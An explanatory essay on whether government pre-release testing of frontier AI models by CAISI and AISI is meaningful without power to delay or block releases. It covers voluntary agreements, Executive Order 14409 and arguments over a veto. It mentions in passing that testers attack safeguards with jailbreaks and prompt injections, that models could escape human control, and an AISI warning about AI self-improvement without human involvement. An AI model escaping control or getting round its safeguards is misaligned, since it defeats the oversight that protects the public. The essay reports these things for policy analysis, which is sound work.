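# Whether government access to AI models before release means anything without the power to delay or block them

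## What government access to unreleased models consists of

A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom have each set up a government body to test some of these models before the public can use them, which is called pre-release access. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, but neither body can stop the release.

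People disagree about whether testing on those terms is worth much, partly because they are vague about what the testers get, what they could do with it, and what would count as "meaningful" access.

### What the testers get

An agency can test a model without its own copy by sending prompts to a version running on the developer's servers. The choice of version matters because the one customers use has safeguards: filters, and training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A tester who asks that version for help with a weapon and is refused learns little about whether the model could have helped. That ability matters because someone may later find a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements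 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not oblige them to do so.

Most of the tests concern national security. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, describes them in the most detail. In cybersecurity, CAISI staff measure how well a model finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and automates the steps of an operation, using both automated tests and people working alongside the model. In biology, they assess its ability to predict and design biological molecules. They also attack the model's safeguards with jailbreaks and with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. AISI studies similar risks and also whether models could escape human control.

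NIST's public announcements of its agreements with developers don't specify how many days the testers have. The 30-day figure cited in most discussions comes from a separate scheme under a June 2026 presidential order.

The developer receives the results because feedback is part of the arrangement. Other parts of the government receive them too, since evaluators from several agencies take part and report through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials with expertise in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The public may learn nothing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, but the announcement left out which models those were and what the testers found.

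### A ladder of powers

Talk of "access" on one side and "power" on the other hides several steps in between. From weakest to strongest, a government body might hold these:

| Power | What its holder can do | Do CAISI and AISI hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Test the model before release | Only when the developer agrees |
| Advise | Tell the developer what the tests found and suggest changes | Yes |
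| Publish | Put the findings before the public | In part: both publish some results |
| Delay | Hold back the release for a set time | No |
| Impose conditions | Allow the release only with certain safeguards or to certain customers | No |
| Block | Forbid the release | No |
| Recall | Order a released model off the market | No |

CAISI and AISI cannot even require developers to give them access. Unlike a food inspector, who can enter a kitchen without the cook's consent, they come by invitation, and a developer that withdrew the invitation would break no testing law.

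Government testers' position is most mixed when it comes to publishing their findings. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI needs nobody's consent to test such a model or write about it. With an unreleased American model, it depends on the developer's goodwill, and the developer might not invite it back after a harsh public verdict.

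The power to impose conditions and the power to block are in practice one legal authority, because whoever can refuse a release can also set terms for allowing it, so "power to block" usually covers both. Any power to delay or block also needs a default rule that determines whether the developer may release the model if the agency has not answered by its deadline. A recall works only on models that the developer hosts, because nobody can retrieve weights that thousands of people have already copied.

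Government departments other than the testers have latent powers, meaning legal powers made for another purpose that they could use to restrict a release. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) mentions that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. CAISI's own powers did not change.

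### From the 2024 agreements to those of May 2026

The British institute was founded slightly earlier. The UK government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does research and testing, but it is not a regulator.

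The Commerce Department established the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It has since been renamed twice. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first agreements of the kind between the US government and the industry. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms: the institute would get major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release", work with the companies on how to evaluate and reduce risks, and offer feedback on possible safety improvements together with its British partner. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda non-legally binding, so a company that stopped sending models would break its word but no legal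 obligation.

These agreements stayed in place after President Trump rescinded the policy behind them, Biden's order, on 20 January 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The testing still grew, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including evaluations for national security.

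On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The two rounds of announcements name five developers, and Meta is not among them. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. NIST's stated purposes also changed, from advancing the science of AI safety in 2024 to a 2026 list of information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. That understanding would be useful to officials even if no developer changed a model in response.

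The centre's current remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The NIST page that sets out this remit is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The newest name, which is less familiar than CAISI, probably follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page that NASA revised in November 2026, cites the same order as the reason for the agency's own change of vocabulary.

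*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

A presidential order in June 2026 set up a second route to access, alongside CAISI's agreements and with other agencies in charge. It came after Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers the release of frontier models, is less than a page long. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the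 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to carry it out. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

Clause 3(a) calls for a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it, although CAISI might still test that model under its own agreements. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot check whether a model should have qualified. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

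Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, which the agencies are to design together with developers. It has three parts:

- Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- Under 3(b)(ii), the developer can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the officials who handle it.
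- Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, organisations such as infrastructure operators that get the model before everyone else.

Under 3(b)(ii) of the order, the government's access period runs back from the model's release to trusted partners. SiliconANGLE described it as 30 days before public release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then the public, and the order sets no minimum gap between the last two stages. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government four days would still comply with the text. An earlier draft had 90 days. The developer's schedule determines the timing, since the period is counted from its planned release date. The order has no default rule for when the government doesn't respond, because the developer doesn't need a response to proceed.

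Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 of the same order preserves whatever authority the law already gives to any department, which leaves export controls and other latent powers unchanged. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable right against the government under the order, so a developer that felt pushed into waiting for consent could not sue on the basis of 3(c).

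Section 3 also attaches no consequence to a bad result. If the NSA's tests show that a model can take down a power grid, the officials know, the developer may know, and the two can discuss which utilities should get the model early. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the scheme could fail: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find dangerous capabilities.

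### The framework that nobody published

The 60 days ran out on 1 August 2026, and a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not disclose the framework itself, although it was unclassified. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of companies and told them, according to Semafor, that the document would stay private. Some in the industry worried that firms that had not been briefed would not opt in to a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Under de facto licensing, developers wait for official consent although no law requires it.

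*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the framework would focus on the leading models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt all open-weight models. In one respect, pre-release testing matters most for open-weight models, because no one can withdraw them after release. The exemption still has some logic, because open-weight models were then less capable than the top American models, and many come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

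Pressure to publish grew in September. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to the president (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller firms had mostly been left out of the administration's conversations.

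The lawsuit has so far produced little more than an inventory. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over the key documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement with the plaintiffs. The fullest account of the refusal is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, which worked from the government's letter and index. The office withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The government's grounds for withholding it included the exemption for national security secrets, which seems hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was not classified.

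Another 28 of the records are messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase of the index. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date of the framework, so officials were already approving early recipients before the rules for doing so were finished. "Cleared" is a strong word for a voluntary scheme, and the index alone doesn't show whether it means anything more than that the government and a developer agreed on a list, as 3(b)(iii) provides.

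No published text of the framework had surfaced by early December 2026, so people outside the American system cannot tell which of two incompatible descriptions of it is correct. As the order is worded, companies take part voluntarily and keep every decision about release. But Allen (2026) asserts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the plaintiffs' page on the lawsuit, that the executive branch "is now choosing which companies can release their products". Allen is a party to the dispute and offers no document in support, though the group is suing to obtain the relevant documents.

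### Three things "meaningful" could mean

When someone calls pre-release access meaningful, or denies that it is, they may have any of three tests in mind.

One way access can matter is if the findings make the released model different from what it would otherwise have been. A developer might repair a safeguard, retrain the model, leave out a feature or delay the launch because of what the testers found. This is what NIST means by voluntary product improvements. A power to block is most directly relevant here, because it settles what happens when the agency wants a change and the developer does not.

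A second is whether the findings change what other people do. If a bank spends the month before release patching the flaws that a model can find, the model will do less harm even if it comes out unaltered and on schedule. Much of Executive Order 14409 is meant to help defenders prepare in this way. Besides the trusted partners of section 3, it provides for a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and for help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in getting defensive tools. Defenders most need early warning and enough time to act on it. A veto could give them that time, but so could a developer's promise to wait.

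The third is whether the public can hold someone to account. This requires outsiders to be able to learn what the agency tested, what it found, and who decided what, so that they can blame the right person if things go wrong. The coalition's September letter is about this, and is aimed more at the government than at the developers. Legal power does not by itself make an agency accountable. An agency with a secret veto would be harder to hold to account than one that can only advise, because it would make the decision itself and nobody could see its reasons.

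An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. If CAISI privately warns a developer about a weak safeguard and the developer fixes it, the product changes but the public doesn't find out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the reverse case. Anyone can read about it, and a company choosing a model can act on it, but people had already downloaded the weights before CAISI finished.

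## The case that access without a power to block is not oversight

In May 2024, when AISI was six months old, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in *Safety first?* that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It drew a comparison with medicines, where drug companies help design the standards for clinical trials but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. AISI had no such power over AI models. The institute likened this to testing a new drug by the manufacturer's own standards and then letting the manufacturer decide whether to sell it.

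People who hold this view accept that testers find real problems, but they argue that if the company's opinion always wins when it disagrees with the testers, the government is giving advice and should not call it oversight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI policy.

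### Why a developer might ignore a finding

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue and pays for only some of the damage. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. A court might order the developer to pay compensation, but no company can pay more than it owns. Beyond that amount, further damage costs the developer nothing, so its share of the total loss shrinks as the disaster grows.

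Competition further discourages caution. A developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival, and it can't be sure that waiting makes anyone safer, since the rival may release something just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, acknowledges that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites passages in Meta's framework and in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy on what each company might do if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without proper safeguards. A single company can reasonably drop its own safeguards at that point, because its restraint would achieve little. If every company reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A law that binds all of them removes that excuse,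 at least for companies that one country can regulate.

On this argument, a developer would act on most findings because most are easy to fix. If testers discover a jailbreak that a better filter would stop, the developer will probably fix it, because the flaw would embarrass the company after launch. The developer is more likely to ignore a finding when the only real remedy is to spend months retraining the model or to keep it off the market. That is most likely when the same capability makes the model both dangerous and marketable. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is valuable to both programmers and attackers. A long record of small fixes is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do with a finding that threatened the launch.

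Developers might still heed some grave warnings without being forced to. A model that was obviously about to cause a catastrophe would endanger the company and its staff too, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public without any order to do so. The harder cases are those where testers believe there is a small chance of disaster and the company believes the chance is much smaller. Nobody can settle that disagreement before release, and the company has a strong financial interest in the lower estimate.

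In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but that CAISI's role should be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and they would remain liable for severe harm. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is "not really a gate". Khan thought disclosure and liability would be workable for most of what OpenAI proposed. They would be weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. This case for a veto is much narrower than the Ada Lovelace Institute's, which extended to products such as voice-cloning systems that help fraudsters. Fraud is serious, but its victims can sue, and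 a regulator can act after the first cases.

Khan also criticised OpenAI's default rule, which would let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers. This would weaken the requirement most when testers had too much work.

### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's access to models before release has depended on the goodwill of both developers and the US government. In its 2024 piece, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models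 with the British before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

A power to block would give Britain some leverage, since it could refuse to let a company sell an untested model to a market of nearly 70 million people. But a power to compel access would give it much the same leverage without a veto over the release. Neither power would settle what an American company should do when the British government demands access to a model and the US government asks the company to refuse.

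### Testing as endorsement

An inspector who cannot block a release may also do harm by making it look officially approved, even when the inspector thinks it is unsafe. Most people who hear that a government institute has tested a product will assume that the institute was satisfied, and few will know that it had no power to stop the release.

Developers cite official testing in their own defence. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* named the US government and AISI among the testers who had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. After the department lifted the order, Anthropic added that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong",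 a remark quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The praise may have been deserved, but the public heard CAISI's opinion from the company CAISI had assessed. Anthropic could have truthfully said that the government had tested Fable even if the testers had privately thought it unsafe.

The risk grows if the companies help to write the tests. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its methods with industry. Khan accepted that some of this was unavoidable, because the companies have the expertise, but warned that the result could lend "the credibility of government judgment to what is effectively industry preference". A developer may also change a model after the testers have seen it, so that the public credits the released version with an earlier version's result. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this "bait-and-switch".

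The risk that official testing will mislead people is, by itself, the weakest argument for a veto. Official approval is a stronger endorsement than an official test, so a careless agency with a veto would mislead people more. It would at least have to answer for its decision, and it could limit its approval to one version of a model. But testers who were free to publish their doubts could correct most false impressions without a veto.

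### Speaking softly with a large stick

A power to block can work even if a government hardly ever uses it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, explains why. They describe enforcement as a pyramid. Most dealings between inspectors and firms take place at the base, where the regulator relies on persuasion. The levels above are, in order, warnings, fines, prosecution and the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the firm puts things right.

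Ayres and Braithwaite start from the mixed motives of firms. Some managers want to behave well and resent an inspector who treats them as crooks, so a regulator that punishes first loses their help. Others obey only when it is in their interest, and they will take advantage of a regulator that never punishes. Because an inspector can't reliably tell the two apart in advance, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a form of tit for tat, taken from game theory, in which the regulator cooperates first, penalises a refusal, and forgives once the firm cooperates. The threat of a penalty matters even at the base of the pyramid, where the regulator relies on persuasion, because a manager who knows that a refusal could end in the loss of a licence has good reason to agree to a modest request over the telephone.

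CAISI can use only persuasion, the base of the enforcement pyramid. If it asks a developer to hold a model back for three weeks and the developer declines, it can only ask again. The theory also explains why a veto shouldn't be judged by how many releases it has stopped. An agency may never have blocked a release because its power is useless, or because the threat of a block is enough to make companies comply, and only the companies' behaviour can show which.

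The same theory suggests that CAISI would need milder sanctions as well as a veto. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can rarely bring itself to use it, because the punishment would be out of proportion to most offences, and firms know this. Tit for tat also has a weakness when applied to AI, because it assumes that everybody survives a firm's first refusal to cooperate. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the regulator has no second chance to prevent the harm. In such cases it would need to be able to use its strongest sanction without trying milder ones first.

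### Who should decide, and by what standard

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known supporter of a power to block, which would apply to his own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, he wrote that governments should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would include protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

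Amodei had not always asked for this. According to the essay, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore campaigned for transparency laws. Amodei changed his position after Mythos showed how much damage a model could do to computer security.

The company's detailed proposals (Anthropic, 2026) set out options for legislators and are more tentative than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports or independent evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the problem, or, in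 extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. But most of these remedies come after a release, whereas an airliner needs its certificate before it carries passengers. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would make it go to court first.

In its statement on the June order, Anthropic objected to the order but repeated its support for blocking. It wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) compared the order with Amodei's essay and concluded that Congress would have to set the standards and procedure if the federal government intended to switch models on and off.

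Several members of Congress have proposed giving the government power to block releases. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, complained in June that Executive Order 14409 let companies release models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He added, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, that the order "fails to define procedures" for responding to the threats it uncovers. By December Beyer and two colleagues had drafted a bill, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill goes furthest because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced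 model, whereas under Anthropic's menu a release goes ahead unless somebody objects.

Others would give the decision to a different body. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That is closer to a recall than to a check before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute originally wanted AISI and the regulators of particular industries to have the power to block releases. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the institute preferred a dedicated British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

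Campaign groups agree on the need for binding rules more than on a government veto over releases. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others wrote to the Senate's leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not say whether an official should be able to stop a release. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders that would go well beyond a veto, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a new Cabinet department to police the industry.

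### The charge of self-interest

Amodei's proposal invites the suspicion that Anthropic would profit from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance", and the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* said Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The rules could plausibly help Anthropic, because evaluations, security programmes and lawyers are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one, and rules that resemble what Anthropic already does would cost it the least.

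Anthropic's answer is to cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold exempts nearly every start-up, but a well-funded challenger could cross the spending line before it had sold anything, and such challengers are the most likely to threaten Anthropic's position.

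Defenders also point to Amodei's consistency. Ojha writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei "made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead". That is true of his warnings about risk, but his call for a power to block is new by his own account, and so dates from a time when Anthropic was leading. Better evidence of sincerity is that Anthropic kept supporting such a power after the government had shut off Anthropic's best models, though a company in that position has its own reasons to prefer a statute to a letter from the Commerce Department.

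None of this affects the argument about incentives, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has no model to sell, made two years before Amodei. A commercial motive is a reason to scrutinize the details of a scheme, such as where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests. It is a weaker reason to drop the veto, because most of the burden on newcomers comes from compulsory testing. Khan raised the same worry about OpenAI's plan, even though it included no power to block, describing its audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier.

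## The case that access works without a power to block

The Trump administration's stated position on who should decide is the opposite of Amodei's. In July 2026 a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official said that "no such permission is required or granted", that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official cited Executive Order 14409, but the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only section 3.

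The official did not explain why the decision should lie there. The White House gives a reason in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*: American companies lead the world in AI, and the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". In May, before the order existed, the White House was considering a formal review of new models, and some officials already wanted the government to get first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which cited the New York Times.

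Some opponents of a veto reject it outright, and others think it is too early. The White House and OpenAI both reject it. OpenAI's June proposal would make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, takes the milder view that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". The British ministers who designed AISI took neither side. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said AISI was "not a regulator" and would have no responsibility for release decisions, but it expected AISI's research to inform later regulation and did not rule out that another body might hold the power to block a release.

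### Would developers share less?

A developer can comply with a testing law by handing over its model and telling the testers very little. It can also choose to show them an early version while there is time to change it, say which abilities surprised its own staff, and lend them engineers who know how to get the best out of the model. Testers need this help because they can easily underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails at a hacking task may succeed with better instructions or software tools. The UK government listed this "evaluation-capability gap" among the problems it wanted AISI to study.

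If the testers could block the release, anything an engineer told them might become evidence for blocking it. The company's lawyers would want to check each answer first, and the government might learn less as a result. The Tony Blair Institute therefore wanted a law to make AISI independent of ministers without making it a regulator, because that role would "threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body".

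Cooperation has given testers valuable access. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, told MPs that AISI had "logging-free access", meaning that developers would not use its questions in any future version of a model. His evidence is recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). This protection matters because a question about a biological weapon can reveal what the state knows. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in 2026, AISI was the only non-American body allowed to judge the model's safety. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which counts the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap, says that voluntary cooperation made AISI's work possible and needs protection.

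None of this shows that developers would have given less to a tester with legal power, because AISI has never had any. The American experience suggests they might have given just as much. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Anthropic and OpenAI both helped CAISI after that. CAISI tested Anthropic's revised safeguards, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions about GPT-5.6, as Axios reported. In May, Axios had reported that the leading companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Fear of compulsion seems to have encouraged cooperation. It's harder to know how frank the companies were, since a developer that wants restrictions lifted will readily send engineers to reassure the testers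 but may not volunteer bad news.

AISI also lost access even though it had no veto for developers to fear. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption the White House requested in September lasted 17 days.

### Separating the tester from the decider

Supporters of a power to block answer the argument about cooperation by proposing to give that power to somebody other than the testers. AISI could remain a technical institute that developers trust, while a separate regulator decided whether to delay or block releases.

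The Tony Blair Institute cited Britain's National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health data, to explain why AISI should stay out of regulation. The Guardian is legally independent of the health department but can only issue guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. But the example supports the other side equally well, because the Guardian can do without enforcement powers when a separate regulator has them.

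The argument about cooperation therefore counts against some proposals much more than others. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make AISI the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards, which would put AISI's relationship with developers at risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute's current plan for a dedicated regulator avoids the most direct form of that risk.

Separating AISI from the regulator would not entirely prevent developers from becoming guarded. If AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, developers would be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to decide without some of the government's best evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute already complains, in MLex's summary, that AISI is "disconnected from regulatory action". As a compromise, AISI could keep ordinary findings between itself and the developer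 but be required to report signs of catastrophic danger. Engineers could then talk freely about a weak filter, though they would still have a reason to keep quiet about the most serious problems. The regulator could learn some of what they withheld through its own legal right to access the model and the developer's internal test results. But it could not force anyone to share hunches about where testers should look, and nobody has measured how useful those hunches are.

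### Learning early

What the government learns from pre-release testing can also be useful, whatever the developer does. The UK government gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and hoped that its evaluations would act as an early warning system. With advance warning, a government can alert hospitals and utilities, pay for better defences or start drafting a law without delaying or blocking the release.

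Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the state has to test models itself because private companies know too little about the gravest cyber and biological dangers to test for them properly. Much of that knowledge is secret. An intelligence agency that knows how a hostile group is trying to make a pathogen can ask a model the questions that would help the group, while the developer has to guess what those questions are.

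Two cases from 2026 support the argument that access is useful without a power to block. According to CEPA, within a week of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, AISI published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. In November, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for a G20 agreement on AI. Britain will host the G20 summit in 2027. AISI cannot block a release, but it influenced what the prime minister asked of other countries.

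Without a power to delay, though, the developer decides how much time people get to act on a warning. The public could not use Mythos when AISI warned about it, but that was because Anthropic had chosen to wait. The time needed depends on the danger. A software company may be able to fix a flaw in a few weeks, but no government could develop, test and distribute a vaccine in the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. The argument shows that access has value without a veto, but not how much more the same information would be worth to a government that could postpone the release.

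### Tests too uncertain for a verdict

Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it. Showing that a model is unable to do it is much harder, since another team with more time or better prompts might succeed. Safeguards are hard to verify for the same reason, since a hundred failed jailbreaks do not prove that the next one will fail. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations might neither find the limits of a model's capabilities nor "assure that safeguards are effective". For that reason among others, it said AISI would not designate any system as "safe".

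An official licence would seem to offer more assurance than such tests can support. The agency would also need a pass mark it could defend in court, and experts might soon want to change it. The Tony Blair Institute said researchers had yet to work out how to evaluate models effectively. It advised Parliament to leave thresholds and test methods out of the main legislation so that technical bodies could revise them.

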